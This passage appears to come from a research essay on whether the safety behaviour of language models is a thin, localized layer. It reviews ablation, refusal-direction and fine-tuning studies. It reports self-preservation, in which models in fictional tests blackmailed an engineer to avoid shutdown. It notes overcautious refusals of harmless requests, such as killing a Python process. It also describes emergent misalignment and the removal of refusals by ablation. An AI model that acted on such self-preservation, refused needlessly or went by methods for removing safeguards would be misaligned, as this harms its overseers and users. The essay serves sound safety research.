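| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | −60.5 | −34.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | −23.3 | −36.0 |

Average accuracy on four general tests never fell by more than 3.7 points. Disabling five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 6 points, though the drop varied widely. Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities tend to be more localized in larger models, but their results only partly support this. The largest Qwen model lost less mathematical ability than the two smaller ones, and the smallest lost the most coding ability.

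In one search on Llama-3.1-8B, switching off a single head lowered mathematics accuracy from 78.5% to 50.4% and left the general average unchanged. Earlier research on two of this model's mathematics heads found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This may explain why so few heads matter so much. Almost every calculation needs this step, so losing it damages mathematics ability as a whole, even though most of the computation happens elsewhere in the model. When Bair and colleagues kept the mathematics heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly, so the mathematics heads were necessary but not sufficient.

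The same search found heads for rhyming and swearing. Switching off five heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of swear words it produced by 80%, though the count doesn't show whether the model had lost the words or had started declining to write them. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the search found no set of heads in this model that caused a large drop in performance when switched off. The small regions it did find for other abilities are therefore unlikely to be purely a product of the method.

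Given these results, a sparse safety region is less surprising, even in a model that post-training has changed broadly, so finding one is weaker evidence for the wrapper view.

### Skills learned in fine-tuning

A defender of the thin-layer view could object that a model learns much of its mathematics in pretraining, so refusal should be compared with other skills that it learns late. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied such skills in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights back into the original model:

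$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

The grafted model uses fine-tuned values for weights where the mask γ is 1 and pretrained values where it is 0. With an optimized mask selecting about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, the grafted model reportedly recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On one set of film reviews, it scored 92.4%, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. In models trained on several tasks at once, the weights selected for different tasks barely overlapped.

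A small region that carried the skill was found when the model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common optimizer for language models, no such region was found unless training included a penalty for changing the weights. The model learned the same task from the same data in both cases. Whether a skill has a small region can therefore depend on the optimizer, and the choice of optimizer is not evidence of how superficial the skill is.

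Reinforcement learning also leaves most weights unchanged when it teaches reasoning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after its developer trained it to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model for over 8,000 steps. The changed weights were spread across all the layers. For two other models, the researchers repeated the training but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first training run and did as well or better on the tests.

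Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes most weights, but it left about 91% unchanged when the examples were selected from the model's own answers. Preference optimization on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses full 32-bit precision throughout, while *The Path Not Taken* argues that training already favours some weights and rounding only makes this visible. These two accounts are compatible, since training can favour some weights while rounding hides the smallest changes to the others. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes more weights as it continues, so the count also depends on when training stops.

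Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller number in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. However, each of the 13 numbers scales a fixed pattern of changes across whole matrices, so the training isn't confined to 13 particular weights.

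One could consistently argue that this kind of reasoning is superficial too, because later training only brings out what the model learned in pretraining. But then small changes would not be evidence of anything special about safety.

### Super weights

Some models can barely function without certain individual weights. Mengxia Yu and colleagues identified these "super weights", and Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag tested them again in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Zeroing two in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13 to almost 48,000. Mistral's dependence on one weight does not show that its command of language is shallow.

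In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that super weights are not universal, but they chose these weights by size alone, whereas the original method selects weights that cause spikes in the activations. The null results show that size is a poor guide to which weights are super weights, and the five models may still have some that this search missed.

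The researchers also tried training only the top-ranked positions, between 100 and 8,192 of them, with everything else frozen. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, again the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised it to 64%, although they ran this control only once. So training only the weights whose removal does the most damage can make a model much worse, and ablation is not a reliable way to find where training stored a skill. Refusal may be different, since Zhao and colleagues did install it by training only the safety neurons.

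### The shortest program that adapts a model

Counting weights is a crude measure of superficiality, because 13 trained numbers and 13 deleted weights have little in common. The program-length measure from Vergara-Browne and colleagues counts information instead. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the task's complexity as

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

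P is a program that can use the model, but its length doesn't include the model itself. P might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of trained add-on weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers built many programs and reported the shortest that reached each score, which gives an upper bound on the minimum.

For mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. Reaching the best scores on instruction following took slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

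These numbers don't quite show that mathematics is more superficial than following instructions, because the targets differ. A score of 72% is good but not the maximum, and bringing a smaller model, SmolLM3, to its best mathematics score took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Any claim that an ability is superficial therefore needs a target score. Post-training made the programs much shorter. In post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement, though the developers had post-trained them on training data for the mathematics and instruction tests.

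The measure also casts doubt on one piece of evidence that safety is special. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* found that restyling achieves more for safety than for reasoning, but it adjusted only the model's output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only this layer was an inefficient way to adapt a model to mathematics, and that other programs were shorter and more accurate. The difference between safety and reasoning may therefore reflect the choice of the output layer more than how deep mathematical ability is.

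They measured no safety task, though they suggest using their approach to judge how easily people could get unsafe abilities out of openly released models. Applying it to refusal would require the length of the shortest program that makes a base model refuse and the length of the shortest one that makes a chat model stop refusing. Ablation studies bear only on the second. The refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat consists of 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Apart from the code to apply the direction, that is an upper bound on the information needed to suppress most refusals, and it is several times longer than the mathematics program.

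### A coherent model that does the opposite

The best reply to all these comparisons is that removing refusal often uncovers an ability instead of destroying one, as we would expect if refusal were a thin layer in front of it. When Christ and colleagues pruned the mathematics weights, by contrast, the model lost an ability. Its answer to a mathematics problem became incoherent, though it still answered other questions fluently.

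The reply is right that refusing is a choice between two things the model can already do. But a small edit can produce a coherent alternative wherever a model makes such a choice. Liu and colleagues added a single direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B, and the model answered in Chinese instead of English on 99.1% of 580 prompts, though the method worked on only three of the 19 models they tried. We wouldn't infer from this result that the model's English is a shallow layer over its Chinese.

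Refusal is more like a choice within mathematics, such as whether to show the working, than like mathematics as a whole, which has no coherent opposite that an ablation could reveal. If a small edit made a model give answers without working, we would learn how the model chooses a format, but not how deep its mathematical ability is.

Qwen learned both languages in pretraining, whereas refusal comes mostly from post-training, so removing refusal takes the model back towards its earlier behaviour. This difference supports the thin-layer view of refusal, but extending that view to everything else post-training taught depends on premise 4, that refusal is the main thing alignment added.

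### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To find out whether refusal is unusually localized, researchers would have to search one model for refusal and for several other abilities in the same way. Most importantly, the searches would have to cover the same kind of component, because changing it can reverse the answer. When SafeSeek could remove only attention heads from a Llama-3.1-8B model, it needed to remove about 91 to reach an attack success rate of 60%. Bair and colleagues cut mathematics accuracy roughly in half with five heads. Mathematics therefore looks far more localized than refusal in this model when measured by the number of heads. But in Llama 2, ablating one head raised attack success from 0.04 to 0.64, according to a result that Liu and colleagues cite.

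Search effort and cutoffs also need to match across abilities. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, searched for safety neurons in several rounds because the most influential neurons can hide backups. In one Qwen model, three successive rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. A single round would have missed 29 of the 105, so researchers will tend to find fewer neurons for an ability if they search once than if they search repeatedly. The cutoff also affects how many neurons they count, particularly if they choose the best one separately for each ability.

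Scoring is harder to equalize. Suppose a mathematics problem takes six steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It then solves the whole problem $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of the time. If an ablation lowers the success rate to 80% per step, the model solves only $0.8^6$, or about 26%. The final score therefore exaggerates the damage to each step. Refusal scores can also exaggerate damage if a model refuses only when some signal passes a threshold, but there is no reason to expect the two exaggerations to be equal.

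No published study seems to have held all of this equal. Liu and colleagues came closest. They applied one ranking method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and ablated the top 50 MLP neurons for each. This reduced the logit gap by 64% for refusal and by 80% for agreeing with a user's false claim. It had no effect on the other six behaviours, which included mathematics, code, factual recall and the choice of language. They suggest that control becomes concentrated in a few neurons when post-training opposes a tendency from pretraining, such as complying with every request.

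This is the best evidence that refusal is different, but only two of the eight behaviours fit the proposed explanation, and the researchers ablated only MLP neurons. They describe mathematics and code as distributed across attention, but Bair and colleagues found small sets of critical attention heads in other Qwen models. Running the search for heads on all eight behaviours in the same model would resolve much of this uncertainty, and it would take only a few hundred evaluations per behaviour.

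## Whether sparsity comes from narrow training or intact pretrained goals

Many abilities depend on small parts of a model, so an explanation of why the safety region is small shouldn't assume that refusal is special. Developers may have trained a narrow behaviour, which needed only a small change. Or post-training may have barely changed the model, leaving intact any goals it acquired in pretraining. People who favour the second explanation usually cite evidence that pretrained abilities survive fine-tuning. That evidence is good, but the claim about goals needs separate evidence.

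### Abilities and goals

If a chat model loses its refusals and then writes a phishing email at a user's request, we learn that it can still write one. Its compliance isn't a sign that a goal from pretraining has resurfaced, because a model that post-training had made eager to help would also comply if it could no longer refuse.

A chat model that no longer refuses can behave very differently from a base model. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) asked the base and chat versions of a small Llama model how to pick a lock. The base version repeated the question. The chat version refused, but it began a guide after the researchers silenced a small set of its neurons. It still answered questions, as post-training had taught it to do.

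It is also unclear what goals a base model could have, because it learns to predict text by people who want very different things. It will tend to continue a fraudster's letter as the fraudster would and a nurse's notes as the nurse would, but a goal in the ordinary sense should stay fairly constant between the two. Base models do have tendencies, for instance in how they predict an AI character will act in a story, and these can matter a great deal. However, a tendency that changes with the apparent author is much weaker than a goal hidden by post-training.

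### A counting task with a planted shortcut

The term "wrapper" comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues' *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), an important source for the claim that fine-tuning leaves pretrained abilities in place. They worked mainly with small transformers and artificial tasks, because it is hard to know exactly which abilities a large language model has or what data it learned them from.

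In the main experiment, they generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar and pretrained a model on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions, they planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by making sure that each string had exactly one more b than it had a's. The model could learn to count b's, or it could go on counting a's and add one:

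$$\text{answer}=g(f(x)),\qquad f(x)=\text{number of a's in } x,\qquad g(n)=n+1$$

Here f is the pretrained ability and g is the wrapper. Both strategies give the right answer on a string with four a's and five b's, but the shortcut wrongly gives five on a string with four a's and nine b's.

The researchers varied three things:

- How many of the pretraining questions about counting had asked about b: 0.1%, 10% or 30%.
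- How many of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut: none, half, 80% or all.
- The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights: a tenth or a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining.

When pretraining included very few questions about b, the fine-tuned model generally did well only on strings that contained the shortcut. When pretraining included more of them, the model also handled strings without the shortcut, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings had lacked it.

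Jain and colleagues then searched the fine-tuned models for the neurons whose removal most improved the original task of counting a's. In models that had rarely encountered b before fine-tuning and were fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and reduced the ability to count b's. Probes also showed that these models still computed the number of a's internally. The researchers got similar results from transformers whose weights they had generated directly from a counting program. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, those models still attended to a's.

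They also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. When b was common in pretraining, the models recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. When b was rare, they took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had previously learned to count only b's. So in the setting where a few neurons could undo the fine-tuning, the surviving ability saved only about a third of the retraining steps.

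In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues pretrained small language models to write simple children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in three ways to avoid twists. Probing showed that the models could still recognize a twist, especially after training at the lower learning rate. When the researchers trained one model to write twists again, the share of its stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. A control model pretrained without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps, though it had caught up after 3,000.

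In some of the models, fine-tuning had barely suppressed twists. After one version of fine-tuning, 69% of stories still had a twist. The story tests also relied on probes and retraining, so they support the claim that abilities survive fine-tuning, but the finding that a few neurons can undo fine-tuning comes from the counting task.

### What the wrapper result implies for refusal

Three conditions held when Jain and colleagues found the small, removable wrapper: the pretrained ability was only weakly relevant to the new task, the fine-tuning data offered a shortcut, and the learning rate was small. A weakly relevant ability helps with the training examples but isn't what the task really requires. For example, someone continuing a film review in the same tone can often succeed by spotting negative words, but will misread "definitely not bad".

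Refusal training meets some of these conditions. Developers usually fine-tune at a much lower learning rate than they used in pretraining. Alarming words may also provide a shortcut, which would explain why some models refuse to say how to kill a Python process. And the refusals in training data are repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how many of the two-word sequences in three sets of safety responses were distinct. The figures were 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2%, compared with 20.5% for ordinary instruction data. As they raised the share of safety data in training from zero to 40%, the rate at which a small Llama model refused harmless requests rose from 63% to 84%. (The 63% is surprisingly high for a model trained on no safety data, so other things were evidently causing refusals too.)

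The analogy is weaker on relevance, because refusal should depend on recognizing harm, which makes that ability strongly relevant. In the counting experiments, a model with a strongly relevant ability mostly learned to use it more, and the small wrapper appeared when the ability was not strongly relevant. If the toy result carries over, a refusal mechanism that can be removed cleanly may rely on a rough proxy for harm. This would support the claim that refusal uses little of what the model understands, but it wouldn't tell us about the model's goals.

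Another difference is that Jain and colleagues knew what the old behaviour was. They could check that a pruned model was counting a's again, because every string has a right answer. The refusal studies mostly compare the altered chat model with the intact one, and a rise in harmful answers doesn't show that the model has returned to its pretrained behaviour.

Their fine-tuning was also narrow. It taught one task, while commercial post-training covers many kinds of request and may include long periods of reinforcement learning. The counting experiment therefore can't show what broad training leaves unchanged. If anything, it supports the narrow-training explanation, because whether a small wrapper appeared depended on the fine-tuning data, the learning rate and how well pretraining had prepared the model for the new task. The researchers chose conditions that encouraged a superficial solution,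 so finding only 5 to 15 neurons doesn't show that fine-tuning is always superficial.

### What exists before refusal training

If refusal is a small change to a pretrained model, we might expect the base model to contain its components already. Chen and colleagues concluded that safety neurons already exist in base models, partly because they could make these models safer by copying in activations from their safety-trained versions. On a scale where lower scores are safer, this moved the Llama 2 base model from 2.2 to −7.2, about two thirds of the way to the fully trained version's −11.8. The results for Mistral and Gemma were similar.

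However, the activations came from a model that had already learned to be safe. The experiment shows that these neurons can carry a safety signal, but not that they did so before safety training. The words that the top neurons in Llama 2 promote don't suggest an earlier role in safety either. Some promote food-related words, and others conjunctions or closing brackets.

Herring and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In each, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Silencing these neurons in the chat versions reduced refusals from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. They counted refusals with a phrase search. A judge's harmfulness scores rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models, compared with 31% in the Qwen models,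 so much of the change in Llama may have been in wording.

The base models had similar neurons, also in the last tenth or so of the layers. But changing those neurons' activations altered the content of the text without affecting refusal, and amplifying them never made a base model refuse. Herring and colleagues conclude that post-training turned an existing ability to tell harmful from harmless requests into a gate that controls refusal. This fits the evidence fairly well, although neurons in the same layers aren't necessarily the same neurons. A fall in refusals is also hard to detect in a model that almost never refuses, and the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused only 4% of requests to begin with. Silencing the neurons in the largest Qwen base model reduced its refusals from 35% to 21%.

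Some published base models may not show what pretraining alone produces. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) excluded the published base version of Qwen3-8B from the safety experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* because that version already included some safety alignment.

OLMo-3-7B is a better subject because its developer has released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson used 25 of them to trace how the model represents moral content, measuring the cosine between directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The moral representation had a cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining after only 1,000 training steps, and 0.999 by late pretraining. A probe distinguished moral from neutral text perfectly at every checkpoint.

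The refusal direction, by contrast, is mostly new in the chat model. The base model has a weak precursor, a direction that separates requests the chat model will later refuse from those it will answer. The cosine between this precursor and the finished refusal direction is 0.155. That is low, but above the value of about 0.012 typical of two unrelated directions in the model, and above the 0.070 given by a stricter comparison that takes account of the model's activations.

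For the step from base model to chat model, the relevant comparison is between 0.757 for the moral representation (the 40-degree rotation) and 0.155 for refusal. Comparing 0.155 with 0.999 would be misleading, because 0.999 covers only changes within pretraining, and the refusal precursor was just as stable by the end of pretraining. The moral representation's whole rotation happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the cosine stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

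These results fit the narrow-training explanation. Post-training built a new mechanism for refusing, while the existing representation of right and wrong kept most of its structure. But that representation isn't a goal, since a model needs it to write a convincing villain as much as to give good advice. Finding it intact therefore doesn't show what the model is inclined to do.

### Stances after post-training

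To find out whether post-training changes inclinations, researchers can ask the model questions that call for a judgement at several points during training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and put 550 questions to them on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue. For a topic T and a stance s, the drift between two points in training, t and t′, is

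$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

where v is the average probability of that stance.

Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the data. Training a 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral response on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral response by 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. The two models had the same pretraining but ended up expressing different stances. If these stances count as values, post-training changed the model's values.

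Standard preference optimization changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in a typical dataset expressing similar values, which provides little signal for changing the model's stances. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took different stances, preference optimization did reshape the model's values. Even with standard data, some changes weren't small, such as one method's 0.27 increase in support for action on climate change.

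A supporter of the thin-layer view could reply that a stance expressed in chat is itself superficial. This point has some merit, especially for the neutral responses, because the WildChat answers came from a model known for noncommittal replies. The fine-tuned models may have learned only a manner of speaking. To show a deeper change, researchers would need to test whether a model's stance on immigration also affects other tasks, such as summarizing a report on the subject.

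### Training on cases and training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined behavior more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from Anthropic. Earlier tests had found that some models would act in seriously harmful ways in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of training would prevent this in general.

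Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a dilemma much like the ones in the test and did nothing wrong. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But these models did not do better on separate audits that looked for other kinds of misconduct, so the training had taught them to behave well mainly in situations that resembled the test.

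Another dataset, in which the *user* has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked better. It was about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of transcripts but improved the test result just as much, and the model trained on it did best on overall misconduct in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate of misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles.

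So the same model can learn good conduct narrowly or more broadly, depending on what its training data explains. This is some of the best evidence that narrow results can come from narrow training. A test that resembles the training data may not distinguish narrow learning from broader learning, which is also a problem for refusal benchmarks. But the researchers did not look for safety regions in any of these models, so we don't know whether the broader training also changed more of the network.

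The researchers' explanation of the original failures partly supports the idea that pretrained tendencies remain intact. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and they think that in unfamiliar agentic situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. It behaved worse, for instance, when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This looks like a pretrained tendency that persisted in situations safety training hadn't covered.

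However, the tendency was easy to change. The researchers trained base models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well, few of which related to blackmail. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. If polite behavior had been hiding a fixed goal, training on these documents and stories should have had less effect.

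### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws, and the models also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for teaching purposes. The models' behaviour apparently changed because of what the examples implied about the assistant, not because of the code itself.

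In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. Giordani compared the probabilities that the base, chat and misaligned versions of a Qwen coding model gave to harmful text, such as a wish to kill dangerous people. The probabilities were similarly high for the base and misaligned versions and low for the chat version.

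But any model that has stopped suppressing harmful text will give that text a higher probability, whether or not the model otherwise resembles its base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scoring the responses of seven misaligned models and their base models to each of 320 questions about harmful topics. Each misaligned model's scores differed significantly from its base model's. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.30, so the base model's scores accounted for about 9% of the variation between questions. The misaligned models had kept something from pretraining without becoming base models again, though some of the correlation may just mean that certain questions draw bad answers from any model.

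Huang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a model has returned to its original state just because it behaves like the base model. They trained base models to be safer, trained them further until their safety scores fell back to about where they had started, and then repeated the original safety training. The models learned faster the second time, and the effect grew with the length of the first round, so that round had left a lasting change even though the safe behaviour had gone. Misaligned behaviour likewise returned quickly with further bad examples after benign training had removed it within a few steps.

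Emergent misalignment is a problem for both explanations of sparsity. The narrow-training explanation can't assume that a narrow dataset changes only a narrow behaviour. The thin-layer view has to account for damage that went well beyond refusals. A chat model normally gives a benign answer when asked what it would wish for, and the question contains nothing to refuse. If training on insecure code removed that answer, post-training must have produced it, so alignment had covered more than refusal. Giordani also found a direction in the model's activations shared by insecure code and other harmful responses. Alignment can evidently affect many kinds of behaviour and still be fragile, if those behaviours depend on something they share.

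### Experiments that vary the breadth of safety training

The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to vary how broad the safety training is and measure the size of the resulting safety region. No published experiment appears to have done both, though several have varied the breadth of training and measured how well safety lasts.

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained Llama and Gemma base models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many different styles. More varied responses made the models safer. When they then trained the models further on harmful examples or ordinary instructions, those that had learned from less varied responses lost their safety faster, even when they had started out equally safe.

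Their theory offers a reason. Training meets a kind of resistance from the model's existing habits, which they call the rebound force. In the simplest case, where learning about one token doesn't affect any others, it is

$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-\,\pi^{+}\sum_i\left(\tilde\pi_i^{+}\right)^2+\pi^{-}\sum_i\left(\tilde\pi_i^{-}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe response, and $\tilde\pi_i^{+}$ and $\tilde\pi_i^{-}$ are the probabilities of token i at this point in safe and unsafe responses. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe responses vary so much that the second term is close to zero. If every safe response begins with "I", the first sum is 1 and the force is −0.9. If the safe responses are spread evenly over ten opening words, the sum is 0.1 and the force is −0.09, so a model that has learned one stock refusal is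 pulled back ten times as hard.

The researchers could not measure this force in real models, so their experiments show only that the overall pattern is consistent with it. They also varied how the responses were written, but a model can learn to refuse requests in forty styles without learning anything new about honesty or fairness.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) comes closer to varying the content. It describes adding several kinds of safety data to pretraining one at a time and testing each model after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With unfiltered data, 38.8% of attacks succeeded. Rewriting unsafe text responsibly helped reduce this to 33.6%, and examples of refusal reduced it further. The greatest improvement came when the data included moral education. But each stage added data as well as variety, so the improvement may not all be due to breadth.

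Other studies point the same way. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found in a small test that models trained on several kinds of safety data kept more of their refusals after an edit to the refusal direction than models trained on a narrower mix. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) found that models trained on longer refusals that gave reasons still refused over 90% of the time after a similar edit. Both results suggest that broader or richer training makes refusal harder to remove, but they don't show that refusal takes up more of the network, because redundancy alone can make it more robust.

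For a proper test, researchers would train several copies of one base model on the same number of examples, with the same optimizer and learning rate. One copy would learn only to refuse, while another would also learn to admit mistakes, give frank advice and deal fairly in negotiations. The researchers would then run the same search on each copy, plot how many refusals disappear as they remove more weights, and check what happens to the other behaviours.

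If the region grew with the breadth of training, that would support the narrow-training explanation. But it might not grow even if that explanation is right about existing models, because both copies could have the same small refusal gate, like the wrapped and reshaped models in the toy example.
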